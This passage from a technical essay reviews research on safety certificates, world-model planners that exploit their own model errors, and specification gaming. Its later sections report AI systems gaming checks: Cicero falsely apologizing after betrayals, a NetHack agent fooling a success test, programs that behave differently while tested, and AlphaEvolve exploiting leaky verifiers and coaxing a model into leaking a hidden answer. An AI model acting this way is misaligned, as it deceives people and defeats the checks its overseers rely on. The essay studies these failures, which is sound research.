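Selecting among a robot's possible movements can make one kind of unsafe choice more common while making the robot slightly safer overall. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements of a simulated robot arm. At each step, the model proposes N short sequences of movements. A verifier simulates them, scores each for safety and progress on the task, and picks the best. The researchers introduced errors only into the verifier's simulation, which in one condition misplaced objects by about 10 centimeters along each axis.

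For this condition, Khattar and colleagues also worked out which of the recorded candidates a strict filter would have chosen if it discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and picked the remaining one that made the most progress. The number of decisions in which the chosen movement passed the filter but actually broke a safety rule rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of this increase may come from 268 decisions that were left out of the 5-candidate count because the filter would have rejected all 5 candidates. No decisions were left out for this reason with 75 candidates.

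The verifier's model includes the objects' positions, so they are not omitted variables, but the modeled positions are wrong. Selection still works the same way, because the error can make a movement look both safe and productive.

Across all 60 tasks and three types of error, the share of runs with a safety violation nevertheless fell, from 10.3% with one candidate to 9.1% with 75. With more candidates to choose from, the verifier can avoid the violations it predicts correctly. A verifier without errors reduced the share to 4.5%, so the errors eliminated about four fifths of the possible improvement.

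## Which unmodeled dynamics a certificate can still cover

The proof behind a certificate covers every sequence of commands that the filter passes, however an optimizer chooses among them. Optimization pressure may therefore seem unable to weaken a correct certificate.

This objection is right about everything the proof covers. Let U be the set of command sequences that the filter passes, and let W be the set of ways the rest of the world can behave under the certificate's assumptions. The certificate establishes that

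h(x(t)) ≥ 0 at all times, for every u in U and every w in W

As long as the world behaves in one of the ways in W, no approved option can make h negative, so a search through a million plans is as safe in this respect as a single random draft. If it behaves in some other way, the proof does not apply, and some sequences in U may be safe and others not, so it matters which one the optimizer picks.

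An omitted variable can cause harm by changing how h moves, as a slow motor does when h is the distance to a wall, or it can be a harm that h does not measure, such as the load on another company's service. Robust certificates deal with the first kind by proving the same result for a larger W.

### Learning behind a perfect filter

Reinforcement learning puts steady pressure on a safety filter. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that this pressure is harmless when the filter is perfect. Given a list of failure states, they find the largest set of states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. A perfect filter allows every action certain to keep the system in this set and replaces any other action with one that is.

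Such a filter keeps the system safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm. An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this type also converges with the filter in place. If the trained policy's return is within ε of the best possible with the filter, it is also within ε of the best return of any safe policy, provided that the same filter stays in place.

The theorem assumes that every training episode starts in the safe set, that rewards are bounded, and that neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Its strongest assumption is that a perfect filter exists, because a perfect filter is defined in terms of the environment's true behavior and the complete list of failures. Such a filter has no gaps, so premise 2 of the argument is false in this case, and the theorem does not contradict the argument.

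Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to avoid walls and pillars. One filter simulated each proposed action followed by a fallback maneuver, and allowed the action only if the car could still stop. It allowed no violations in five training runs on each of two tasks. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than two standard methods without a filter. Final returns matched or exceeded those of the standard methods. The researchers counted only the collisions and wall crossings that the filters were built to prevent, so the tests could not reveal other harms.

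Later work also relies on approximate filters. *FAITH* (2026) notes that its lemma about an ideal filter does not guarantee that the deployed controller, which uses a learned filter, is safe. In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), robots train and operate with the same filter and learn to avoid unnecessary overrides. A policy that rarely triggers the filter may still be exploiting a gap in the filter.

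A policy may also learn less caution when a filter corrects its mistakes. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, trained policies to steer a simulated point around obstacles to a goal. A policy trained with a filter succeeded in 98.8% of 1,000 test environments with the filter but in only 38.7% without it. A policy trained with no safety measures succeeded in 51.4%. A policy trained with the filter and also rewarded for proposing safe actions succeeded in 92.7% without the filter. The researchers removed the whole filter instead of adding a hazard that it omits, so the experiment only suggests how such policies would behave around an omitted hazard.

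### A motor that responds late

The robot at the wall shows how pressure can expose a missing state. Suppose its speed v does not match the command u at once but approaches it according to

dv/dt = (u − v)/T

where the lag T is 1 second. The certificate's model still treats speed and command as equal, so the filter passes any u up to 10 − x. The actual speed is now an omitted variable. The robot starts at rest at x = 0.

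Suppose a controller always uses the filter's full allowance, so that u = 10 − x. If y is the distance left to the wall, then

y″ + y′ + y = 0

which is the equation of a damped spring that swings past its resting point. The robot gets to the wall after 2.4 seconds, still moving at about 3 units per second. If the wall did not stop it, it would continue to about x = 11.6. A gentler controller with u = 0.2(10 − x) passes the same filter and never reaches the wall.

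| Controller | Filter's limit | Time to reach x = 9 | Farthest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full allowance | 10 − x | 2.1 seconds | 11.6 |
| Gentle, u = 0.2(10 − x) | 10 − x | 10.1 seconds | below 10 |
| Full allowance | 0.25(10 − x) | 7.8 seconds | below 10 |

If the operator rewards the robot for reaching x = 9 quickly, using the full allowance earns much more reward than the gentle controller. Among controllers of the form u = c(10 − x), with c between 0 and 1, all those with c above 0.25 cross the wall, and increasing c makes the robot faster and more dangerous. Premise 4 therefore holds for this objective. Logs from controllers with c below 0.25 would contain no collisions, however many runs the operator recorded.

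Oh and colleagues advise using the most permissive safety filter available. This is good advice if the filter omits nothing, but here a more permissive filter does more damage. If the limit were 4(10 − x), a controller that used the full limit would move the robot to about x = 14.4.

An operator who knows that the lag is at most T can prevent the overshoot by lowering the limit to α(10 − x), with α no greater than 1/(4T). For a lag of 1 second, this gives the limit in the last row of the table. The lower limit protects against every controller, not just the one in the table. To see this, define a new function that includes the speed:

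g = (10 − x)/2 − v

The value of g starts at 5. Its rate of change is −v/2 − (u − v), which equals v/2 − u. Since u is at most (10 − x)/4, this rate is at least −g/2. This satisfies the basic barrier condition, so g never becomes negative. The robot therefore never moves faster than half the remaining distance per second and cannot reach the wall.

The robot is also slower, taking 7.8 seconds to reach x = 9 instead of 2.1 seconds. The guarantee also requires a suitable starting speed. A robot that starts 2 units from the wall, moving at 3 units per second, has g = −2, so the proof does not cover it.

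### A bound measured under gentle use

The operator could instead treat the lag as a disturbance, like the slope that added 0.5 to the robot's speed. Xu and colleagues also show that the original safe set stays invariant if the disturbance shrinks to zero at the set's edge and is small enough outside it. Otherwise, a small disturbance leaves only their somewhat larger set invariant, and that set grows with the bound on the disturbance. Engineers call this weaker guarantee input-to-state safety.

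To use it, the operator needs a bound on how far the actual speed can exceed the command. Under the gentle controller, the excess is never more than about 0.23. If the operator measures this and subtracts 0.23 from the limit, the filter passes any u up to 9.77 − x. A controller that uses this whole allowance makes the speed exceed the command by up to 2.9, and the robot reaches about x = 11.4. The theorem is correct and the measurements were accurate, but the bound failed because the operator took those measurements only under the gentle controller.

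Measuring the excess under the full allowance would not give a sufficient bound either. If the robot first backs up to x = −10 and starts from rest there, both the excess and the overshoot double. A bound is sufficient only if it holds for every command sequence that the filter passes.

### Simplified models and unknown delays

Engineers often certify a simple model and leave the remaining dynamics to a separate tracking controller. In *Model-Free Safety-Critical Control for Robotic Systems*, Molnar, Cosner and colleagues (2021) compute a safe velocity from a robot's position alone, then have a tracking controller follow it. They prove that the robot stays safe if the tracking error shrinks exponentially at a rate λ greater than α and starts small enough relative to the robot's distance from the edge of the safe set. The designer can compute the safe velocity without the full equations of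 motion, but must know that some controller tracks it this well.

In one simulation, a point had to move past two obstacles. Its velocity approached the safe velocity with a lag of 1 second, as in the wall example. The point avoided the obstacles when α was 0.1 or 0.2 but not when it was 0.5 or 1. A real drone and four-legged robot also avoided obstacles using the method.

The tracking assumption is hard to satisfy. With α = 0.5, a robot whose motor has a lag of 1 second overshoots the wall, reaching 10.4. The motor would approach a constant target speed at a rate of 1, which exceeds α, but the target speed keeps falling as the robot nears the wall, so the error does not shrink exponentially. A later extension, *Safety-Critical Control with Bounded Inputs via Reduced Order Models* (2023), also relies on ideal exponential tracking for its guarantee.

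Molnar and colleagues suggest finding a workable α by raising it gradually from zero. This is practical, but the test runs have to use the allowance as fully as the final controller will. In tests with the gentle controller at the wall, α could reach 1 or more without any sign of trouble.

In *Lifting Safety Through Reduced-Order Model Architectures*, de Sa and Ames (2026) show when the safety of a simple model carries over to the full system, for closed and bounded safe sets with smooth edges. They assume that the full system moves exactly as the simple model predicts while it is on the model's safe set. Safety then extends to a surrounding set of full states if and only if the full system, when it starts close enough to the model's safe set, stays near that set and converges to it, at any speed. They also find obstacles that come from the shape of the safe set and of the space of possible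 positions, and they use these to guide the design of a satellite controller.

The theorem applies to a system with a fixed controller. If training later changes the controller, someone has to establish convergence again. The result therefore protects less against optimization than a certificate that holds for every command.

Seiler and colleagues cover an unknown effect on the input without assuming perfect tracking. The system receives u + w instead of u, where w is the unknown effect of a delay or a slow actuator. They do not limit w at any single moment. Instead, they pass the command through a known linear filter to get a signal z, and require that for every time τ

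∫₀^τ e^(αt) (z² − w²) dt ≥ 0

The weighted total of w² up to any moment therefore cannot exceed the same total for z². The bound scales with the command, so a controller that issues larger commands can produce a larger error without violating the assumption. The fixed allowance of 0.23 at the wall did not scale with the command.

In their simulation, a point mass moved past a circular obstacle. An unmodeled delay of 0.13 seconds made the ordinary filter's commands oscillate and caused small safety violations. The researchers then designed a robust filter for any delay up to 0.13 seconds, which took a wider path and stayed safe. The designer can choose how cautious this filter is, but at some moments there may be no command that satisfies its condition, and less cautious settings make this more likely. It is hard to analyze exactly when this happens because the condition depends on past commands.

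### Errors in what the controller measures

Even with a correct model, a controller can act on a wrong estimate of the state. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, add a safety margin to the barrier condition. If s is the strength with which the command can change h, their main example of a margin is

γ₁s + γ₂s²

where the designer picks the positive constants γ₁ and γ₂. If the error in the estimate is small enough, the original safe set stays invariant. Larger errors, up to a second threshold, leave a larger set invariant. The designer can build the filter without knowing how large the error is, but needs a bound on the error to calculate what the filter guarantees.

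They prove a similar result for errors in the command. At the wall, s is 1. With γ₁ and γ₂ both equal to 1, the limit becomes 8 − x. If the actual speed can exceed the command by up to 3, their formula guarantees that the robot goes at most 1 unit past the wall, while the ordinary filter guarantees only that it goes at most 3 units past.

Nanayakkara and colleagues tested the method in simulation, with errors chosen to make the system look safer than it was. A robot had to stay within 1 unit of the center of a corridor while following a path that swung out to 2 units on either side. The ordinary filter failed at an error of just 0.1. Filters with both parts of the margin kept the robot in the corridor up to a threshold error. With both constants set to 2 and an error of 0.1, the robot stayed safe but hardly left the center, so it no longer followed the path. In a second simulation, of a Segway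 with an error of 0.2, the ordinary filter failed and the robust one succeeded.

Sensors can also replace part of a model. Autenrieb and Shin (2024), in *Sensor-Based Safety-Critical Control Using an Incremental Control Barrier Function Formulation*, measure how quickly the system's output is changing instead of predicting it from equations that may be wrong. The filter then only has to calculate the effect of a small change in the command. At the wall, this would mean measuring the robot's actual speed, which reveals the lag directly. They tested the approach in simulations, including one of a hypersonic glider. Designers still have to choose what to measure and bound both the sensor errors and the approximation error.

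### A hidden variable that leaves a trace

Past data can contain information about the effects of a missing variable even when nobody can measure it. Suppose human drivers brake harder when the road is slippery, and their cars record the braking but not the slipperiness. Anyone who estimates the effect of hard braking directly from these logs will underestimate how well it works on an average road, because the hard braking in the logs tends to occur where the tires have little grip.

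*Safety Certificate against Latent Variables with Partially Unidentifiable Dynamics* (Jing and Nakahira, 2025) presents a certificate for this kind of problem that relies on a base policy, which can be as simple as picking actions at random. Let Q(x, a) be the probability of staying safe until the end of the run if the controller takes action a in state x and then follows the base policy. The certificate allows an action only if its Q is at least the average Q of the actions the base policy might take. Some action always qualifies, because the best action cannot be worse than the average. If the base policy's probability of staying safe is above 1 − ε at the start, then at every later step the expected probability of staying safe if the base policy took over from there is at least 1 − ε.

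This is weaker than a guarantee that the system never fails, and it requires strong assumptions about the hidden variable. Given the current visible state, the variable must not depend on earlier actions, earlier states or its own earlier values. Safety must also depend only on the visible state. Estimating Q from biased logs requires further information, which in the paper's example method is a recorded quantity through which the action has its entire effect. Brake pressure might be such a quantity, if pressing the pedal affects the car only by changing the pressure.

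In the simulation, a car had to obey a changing speed limit for 10 steps on a road of unknown slipperiness. Each controller accelerated as much as its safety condition allowed, so the test put pressure on the certificates. Jing and Nakahira's certificate met the 80% target (ε = 0.2), but an ordinary barrier method that estimated the car's behavior from the logs did not. But they gave their method an unbiased estimate of Q, so the simulation did not test how well the method could learn Q from data.

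### Bounds for software and for people

These methods need either a bound on the omitted effect or data that show some trace of it. For a motor, tests at full power can often supply the bound.

For the agent with the two quotas, a larger W would not help by itself because the quotas already hold. The operator first has to add a function that measures the load on the other company's service and then find a bound for it.

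Software sometimes lets an operator create a bound. If the agent can reach the service only through a gateway that passes at most 200 requests per second, and cannot change the gateway's settings, no plan can exceed that rate, however long the agent searches. The gateway bounds only the number of requests, so the other company would have to supply or enforce a limit on the work that each one causes.

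The queue can also be visible in the agent's own data. After the plan has sent 1,000 requests per second for a minute, a service that handles requests in order of arrival would take four minutes to answer a new one, and the operator could include this delay in the certificate. Without the delay or a similar measurement, the queue would violate Jing and Nakahira's assumptions, because it builds up from past requests and the harm is not part of the visible state. A service that confirms each request immediately and does the work later might not produce any visible delay.

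Bounds are harder to find when the omitted variable is, for example, the well-being of a recommendation system's users. No specification gives the maximum harm a feed can do. Surveys can reveal only the effects of feeds people have already used, and a stronger optimizer may choose a very different one. Oh and colleagues' theorem also requires the environment to stay constant, which it may not do, because people change their habits in response to a feed.

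## Planners that exploit errors in their own models

Premise 5 of the argument requires an optimizer strong enough to find gaps. Robot planners are a good place to test how strong it must be, because researchers can compare predicted results with actual ones. Many planners use a world model, a program that predicts how an action will change a scene and is usually trained on recordings. The planner searches for the sequence of actions with the best predicted result, and researchers can then run that sequence in a simulator.

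Model exploitation occurs when errors in a world model change its ranking of plans and optimization leads the planner to a plan that the model overrates. Errors that leave the ranking unchanged do not affect the planner's choice. For example, a model that underestimates the travel time of every route by ten minutes still ranks the routes correctly. Agents can exploit bugs in simulators and games in a similar way.

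### Two models that rank policies differently

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a formal definition. Let T describe how the world really responds to actions, and let T′ be the model. Let J_T(π) be the average total reward of a policy π if the world follows T. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Someone who switches from π to π′ because it scores better in the model then gets a worse result in reality.

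The main theorem applies when the available policies include at least one policy together with all slight variations of it, and neither model gives every policy the same value. Under these conditions, the two models either rank all the policies identically or are exploitable. The proof looks at small changes to a policy. If some small change raises the value under one model and lowers it under the other, the policies before and after the change are a pair that the two models rank in opposite orders, so the models are exploitable. If no such change exists, the same directions are improvements under both models everywhere, and the paper proves that the models must then rank all policies the same way. The theorem still applies if we consider only nearly optimal policies.

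Two models that rank policies differently disagree about some pair by definition, so the theorem only rules out the case where every disagreement is a tie in one of the models. It does not show that an optimizer will reach a pair that the models rank in opposite orders, or that the loss will be large.

A planner choosing from a short list of policies sometimes cannot exploit errors in its model. In one of the paper's examples, the system starts in either of two states with equal probability. The first policy earns a reward in both states, the second in only one, and the third in neither. Every possible model ranks them in that order, so no error in the model can change the planner's choice. The paper leaves open which conditions would guarantee safety for finite lists in general.

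It also proves a limit on the damage. Call a pair ε-exploitable if both differences in the definition exceed ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the most by which the two models disagree about the probability of any outcome of a single step. A reward t steps ahead counts γ^t times as much as an immediate one, which gives an effective horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. The pair is not ε-exploitable if this horizon is at most

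H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The simplest example in the paper has two states, which could be a running machine and a broken one. A running machine earns 1 per step, and a broken one earns nothing and never recovers. In reality, the machine has a slow setting that is safe and a fast setting that breaks it with probability δ at each step. The model swaps the risks of the two settings, so the best policy under the model always uses the fast one. If δ is 0.01, the model's probabilities for the next step are wrong by only one percentage point.

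| Effective horizon | Real value, slow setting | Real value, fast setting | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 9.2 | 0.8 |
| 11 | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 50.3 | 49.7 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 909 |

For a designer who tolerates a loss of 1, the formula gives H = 11, which agrees with the second row. In other cases, the loss can be far smaller than the bound. In two examples with three states and a horizon of 10, the models are exploitable only up to ε = 0.66 and ε = 4.35, while the bounds are 8.79 and 8.52, respectively.

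As with the motor's lag, tests on recorded data cannot establish δ, because a planner is free to choose actions that nobody recorded.

### Executing the plan after every round of search

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) measured how often a longer search replaces a good plan with a bad one. They tested three published world models, DINO-WM, LeWM and JEPA-WM. Each model converts a camera image into numerical features and predicts how they will change over a block of five actions. The planner rates a plan by how close its predicted final features are to those of a goal image.

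The main planner used by Tian and colleagues relies on the cross-entropy method. It draws 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost, and draws the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those 30. After 30 rounds, it returns the distribution's average as its plan. They also ran each round's average in the simulator from the starting position, without giving the planner the result.

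In the Wall task, an agent has to reach a goal through a door between two rooms. With DINO-WM, 56% of the plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, although the predicted cost kept falling. With LeWM, success fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task.

Tian and colleagues define a planner's adversarial rate as the share of problems that the final plan fails, among those that the plan from at least one round solved.

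| Task | Problems | Solved in some round | Of these, failed by the final plan | Adversarial rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 148 | 122 | 64 | 52% |
| Cube | 200 | 152 | 25 | 16% |
| TwoRoom | 200 | 165 | 12 | 7% |

The final plan failed 90 of the 148 Wall problems, so the overall failure rate was 61%, not 52%. Those 90 include 26 problems that no round had solved.

The adversarial rate can overstate the harm from longer search, because each problem has 30 chances to count as solved. If borderline plans succeeded or failed at random from round to round, some problems would be solved early and unsolved at the end even if the success rate never changed. The fall in the success rate is a better measure of harm, and it is large only on Wall.

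Across 13 combinations of world model, task and planner, the rate was between 14% and 68% in seven and at most 8% in the other six. With DINO-WM and the same planner, it was 52% on Wall but zero on two other tasks.

On Wall, there is direct evidence that the search increasingly selected for error. Tian and colleagues ran 50 of the planner's candidates from a given round and compared their predicted and true costs. In round 10, a gap of 1 in predicted cost between two candidates corresponded to an average gap of 0.85 in true cost. By round 20, it corresponded to an average gap of only 0.44.

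The problem came from the training data. In the images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but the stored positions record only one. The model learned from both and underestimated how far large actions would move the agent. Further training on corrected positions lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 5% and raised final success from 39% to 82%. The study's most dramatic result thus came from this mistake, which ordinary tests of the model's accuracy had not revealed.

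### The round-trip check

Tian and colleagues also looked for a repair that doesn't require finding the mistake. Scores computed from the model's predictions barely distinguished failing plans from successful ones, because the planner had already selected plans whose predicted results looked good. Restricting actions to the range in the training data reduced the adversarial rate on Wall to 37% but left it at 16% on Cube, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions in ways the model mispredicted.

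Their round-trip check works backward from the predictions. A small network learns from recordings to estimate the sum of the five actions in a block from the features before and after it. It cannot recover the individual actions, since many blocks with the same sum lead to the same place. During planning, the network reads the predicted features and estimates what the actions must have been. If r is the average squared difference between these estimates and the planned sums, the planner minimizes

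predicted cost + λ·r

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a good plan has a predicted cost of 0.3 and a mismatch of 0.02, while a bad plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.5. Without the check, the planner chooses the bad plan. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.32 and 0.6, so it chooses the good one.

The check raised final success from 39% to 76% on Wall, from 64% to 79% on Cube and from 77% to 81% on TwoRoom. Without the check, stopping at the best round would have given 56% on Wall. But doubling the search to 60 rounds lowered success on Wall from 76% to 65% even with the check. Where the adversarial rate was already low, the check brought no significant gain, and in one case success fell from 67% to 52%.

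### When more search helps

Search often improves real outcomes even with a flawed model. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) compared a small search (5 rounds of 64 candidates) with a larger one (30 rounds of 300). With JEPA-WM, the larger search raised the success rate of a single plan from 12.5% to 67.4% on PushT, a block-pushing task, and from 27.1% to 73.6% on Wall. They tested only these two sizes, so they could have missed a peak in between. Replanning after executing only the first part of each plan and observing the result also raised success on a maze task from 77.1% to 91.0%.

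*Search or Scoring?* (Jia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why results differ between tasks. A planner may fail because it never tries a good plan that its score would have ranked first, or because the score ranks a bad plan above a good one. More search can fix only the first kind of failure. To tell the two apart, the researchers scored a known solution to each problem the planner had failed to solve. In 29 of 34 failures on PushT with DINO-WM, the known solution scored better than every plan the search had tried. This was true in none of the 67 failures on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks.

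They then gave the planner four times as many candidates per round.

| Task | World model | Solved, usual search | Solved, larger search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PushT, 96 problems | DINO-WM | 62 | 70 |
| PushT, 96 problems | JEPA-WM | 68 | 70 |
| Metaworld, 112 problems | DINO-WM | 45 | 43 |
| Metaworld, 112 problems | JEPA-WM | 27 | 34 |

The changes on Metaworld could easily be due to chance. The larger search lowered the predicted cost in 108 of the 112 problems, but these reductions had almost no relation to the real cost, so the extra search was mostly wasted rather than harmful.

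The share of failures due to bad scoring can depend on the predictor's numerical precision as well as the task. On PushT, that share rose from 22% to 91% when Jia and colleagues reduced the precision of DINO-WM's predictor to 4 bits.

Two smaller results also show scores improving without better outcomes. *CriticJEPA* (2026) reports that extra optimization in a simulated maze mainly improved the model's score. In Chen's *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), the planner succeeded in 9 of 16 trials with 4 updates for a single planning decision, in 8 trials with 8 updates, and in 7 with 12. This decline is weak evidence because both lost successes came from the same scene.

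In most of these experiments, more search helped or made little difference. The clearest case of harm is Wall with DINO-WM, where the planner ran its standard 30 rounds with an ordinary optimizer.

### Retraining on the planner's own trajectories

Another possible repair is to train the model on the plans that misled it. Parthasarathy, Kalra and colleagues tried this with DINO-WM in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025). Their planner repeatedly adjusts its actions in the direction that lowers the predicted planning loss. They ran its plans in a simulator and trained the model further on the recorded results.

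They also tried adversarial training, which needs no simulator. It shifts recorded states and actions slightly in the direction that most increases the model's error, then trains the model to predict the original outcome. The table gives success rates for a gradient planner that uses Adam, a standard optimizer. Each cell lists the rate for a single plan, then the rate with replanning.

| Task | Original model | Retrained on planned trajectories | Adversarial training |
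|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 54%, 76% | 52%, 76% | 82%, 92% |
| PointMaze | 24%, 68% | 14%, 88% | 70%, 94% |
| Wall | 10%, 80% | 18%, 80% | 34%, 94% |

Retraining on planned trajectories clearly helped only on PointMaze with replanning. On PushT, it corrected the errors it targeted, making the model at least as accurate on planned trajectories as on recorded ones, but the planner did not solve more problems. Optimizing against the repaired model may have led to new errors, as in the stories of behavior that moves after every patch. The search may also have become stuck before it found a good plan. The success of adversarial training does not show which explanation is right, because that training smooths how predicted cost varies with actions, which makes the search less likely to get stuck.

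### A wing optimized for one speed

Optimization can also produce a fragile design for reasons other than model error. In *Pros and Cons of Airfoil Optimization*, Drela (1998) used a flow simulation to optimize airfoils, the cross-sections of wings. One test started from the RAE-2822, a well-known airfoil for near-sonic speeds, and minimized drag at Mach 0.74 while keeping lift constant. The drag coefficient fell 37%, from 0.0178 to 0.0112.

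The optimized airfoil lost most of this gain at speeds other than Mach 0.74. At lower speeds it had considerably more drag than the original, and at higher speeds its drag rose rapidly. A slight bump eliminated the shock wave at the chosen speed, but the flatter surface ahead of the bump caused a strong shock at lower speeds.

Giving the optimizer more freedom made the problem worse. For the wing of a human-powered aircraft, Drela increased the number of adjustable shape features from 5 to 40. Drag at the chosen lift kept falling, but the range of conditions that benefited shrank almost to nothing. Optimizing for six conditions at once produced an airfoil with six bumps, one for each condition. Drela proposes increasing the number of tested conditions in proportion to the number of adjustable features.

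A constraint in the RAE-2822 test had a similar gap. Drela first set a minimum structural thickness by fixing it at a single point. The optimizer kept that thickness and reduced drag by 40%, but it made the rest of the load-bearing section too thin for a passenger jet.

Drela blames the formulation of the problem, not the optimizer, which solved the stated problem correctly. The simulation that guided the optimization also showed the extra drag when Drela ran it at other speeds.

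### Exact models and learned ones

The airfoil is a closer analogy for a safety certificate than the world models are, because a certificate's model may be exact for the variables it includes, whereas a world model can mispredict the quantities it contains. If the certificate's model is exact, no search will find an approved plan that breaks the two quotas. The failure rates on Wall therefore can't be used to estimate how often an agent would overload another company's service.

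The round-trip check does not work here either, because it only detects plans whose predicted states do not fit their actions. If the certificate predicts disk space and processor time exactly, its predictions fit every plan, including the one that sends 1,000 requests per second. Replanning would help only if the agent could observe the queue and its score included the queue.

The effect of selecting by a flawed score does carry over. If plans that cause a longer queue also score higher, a longer search can favor them, just as the search on Wall favored plans with more prediction error.

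Some safety filters learn their models from data and therefore have both problems. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025) describes a world model that, in an unfamiliar situation, predicted that a robot close to failure would suddenly be in a safe state. A filter that relies on such predictions can miss the failure. According to *When World Models Lie* (2026), overly optimistic predictions can also delay a filter's intervention. Even accurate predictions are not enough if the compressed description leaves out a hazard, as it did for the cart on its track. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that a filter set to rarely accept a failure also refuses some safe actions.

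Tian and colleagues' test could be useful even for an exact certificate. An operator could let the agent choose the best of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 approved plans, run each choice against a test copy of the other company's service and measure the queue. The test would have to include searches as long as the agent's real ones. On Wall, the success rate peaked after 11 rounds, so a test that stopped there would have missed the decline that followed.

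## Specification gaming by AI systems

Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of an objective or rule in a way its designers did not intend. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded a learning agent with the points that CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, awards for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there instead of finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* reports that it scored about 20% more than human players on average.

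The objective in CoastRunners was incomplete because it left out finishing the race, whereas in the certificate problem the safety condition is incomplete. A system can have either fault without the other. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, points out that an agent can satisfy all its safety constraints and still game its reward. Suppose a certificate proves that a cleaning robot never leaves its room or bumps into anything, and the robot's reward is the number of floor squares that a sensor registers as clean. A robot that covers the dirt with rugs instead of cleaning it satisfies every constraint and earns the full reward.

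A dirty floor isn't dangerous, so this plan is not a gap. But if the dirt is broken glass, someone may step on the rug and be hurt, so the same plan becomes a gap. Covering the glass also takes less time than carrying it away, so the flawed reward favors the gap, as premise 4 requires.

### Five requirements and what they left out

Several cases in the catalog resemble the certificate problem more closely than CoastRunners does, because in those cases the system met a stated requirement by exploiting something the requirement omitted.

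Cicero is Meta's program for Diplomacy, a board game in which players form alliances and sometimes betray them. Its designers made its messages match its plans, so it generally did not lie about what it was going to do, but this rule did not cover silence. When Cicero was about to betray an ally, a second filter, which checked whether messages were good strategy, rejected every honest candidate, and Cicero sent nothing. Afterwards it often apologized, falsely, for not having seen the ally's message in time, and players often forgave it. The rule did not cover this false claim either, because it was about the past and not Cicero's plans.

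In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders at first won by running away forever behind a wall they carried. The researchers enclosed the playing area and penalized agents for leaving it, but the penalty did not apply to objects. Seekers learned to use ramps to climb over walls, and hiders learned to get the ramps out of the playing area by pushing them into a corner at a particular angle.

One benchmark task in the dungeon game NetHack is to reach a character called the Oracle, several levels down. The success check looked for the Oracle's symbol next to the player but ignored whether the player was hallucinating. One agent passed this check in 40% of its attempts, often without leaving the first level. It ate a yellow mold and hallucinated, which made every monster's appearance change at random until one looked like the Oracle.

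A controller trained to keep the plasma stable in a fusion reactor did not account for mechanical strain. It used magnetic coils built for another purpose, which strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the team not to use the strategy again. The team retrained the controller without access to those coils, and it then controlled the plasma without the strain.

The oldest of these cases dates from 2001. Wilke and colleagues studied small programs that copy themselves and mutate, and wanted to block every mutation that made copying faster. They tested each mutant in isolation and discarded it if it copied faster than its parent. Copying rates eventually rose anyway, because the programs had evolved to recognize the test inputs and stop copying while the test ran. The check omitted copying speed outside the test.

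Some of these cases look like displacement. Stopping during a test helps a program only if there is a test, and removing ramps gained the hiders little while they could still run away. The reactor controller, by contrast, used the extra coils without any restriction pushing it toward them, because they were useful from the start and its objective did not penalize their use.

*AI Finds A Way* contains 26 anecdotes, 16 of them new accounts from the researchers involved. It mostly leaves out demonstrations staged to provoke bad behavior, so it is good evidence that selection reaches omitted variables in ordinary research. It doesn't show how often this happens, because its editors collected surprises and nobody sent them the runs in which a rule worked. The catalog describes unexpected behavior as commonplace, which may be true, but 26 anecdotes from an unknown number of projects cannot establish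 it.

### Imperfect verifiers in mathematics

In mathematics, researchers can often compare an imperfect check with the exact condition it stands for. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. In each round, a language model edits some of the best computer programs so far, a verifier scores the results, and the high scorers are used to start the next round. AlphaEvolve matched the best known solutions to most of the problems and improved on several. It also sometimes exploited flaws in the setup, which the researchers call a "cheating phenomenon".

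Some verifiers are flawed because they check a condition at only finitely many points when it must hold at infinitely many. Suppose a function must never be negative, but the verifier checks it only at whole numbers. The function cos(2πx) passes because it equals 1 at every whole number, even though it equals −1 halfway between them. A finer grid rules out this function but not one that dips below zero between the new points. Georgiev and colleagues wrote a fast verifier with rounded arithmetic for a problem that depended on where a function last changes sign. They describe this verifier as leaky, and they also wrote a slower, more reliable one with exact fractions.

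In another experiment, the programs had to identify a hidden function. They earned 1,000 units for each correct guess and could spend 10 units to ask a simple question of a cheap language model, which had been given the answer but was instructed never to reveal the function completely. AlphaEvolve eventually found questions that made the model mention the function in passing, and the best programs became those that got it to do so fastest. The researchers then restricted the model to "yes" and "no", which worked better, although the model still got many answers wrong.

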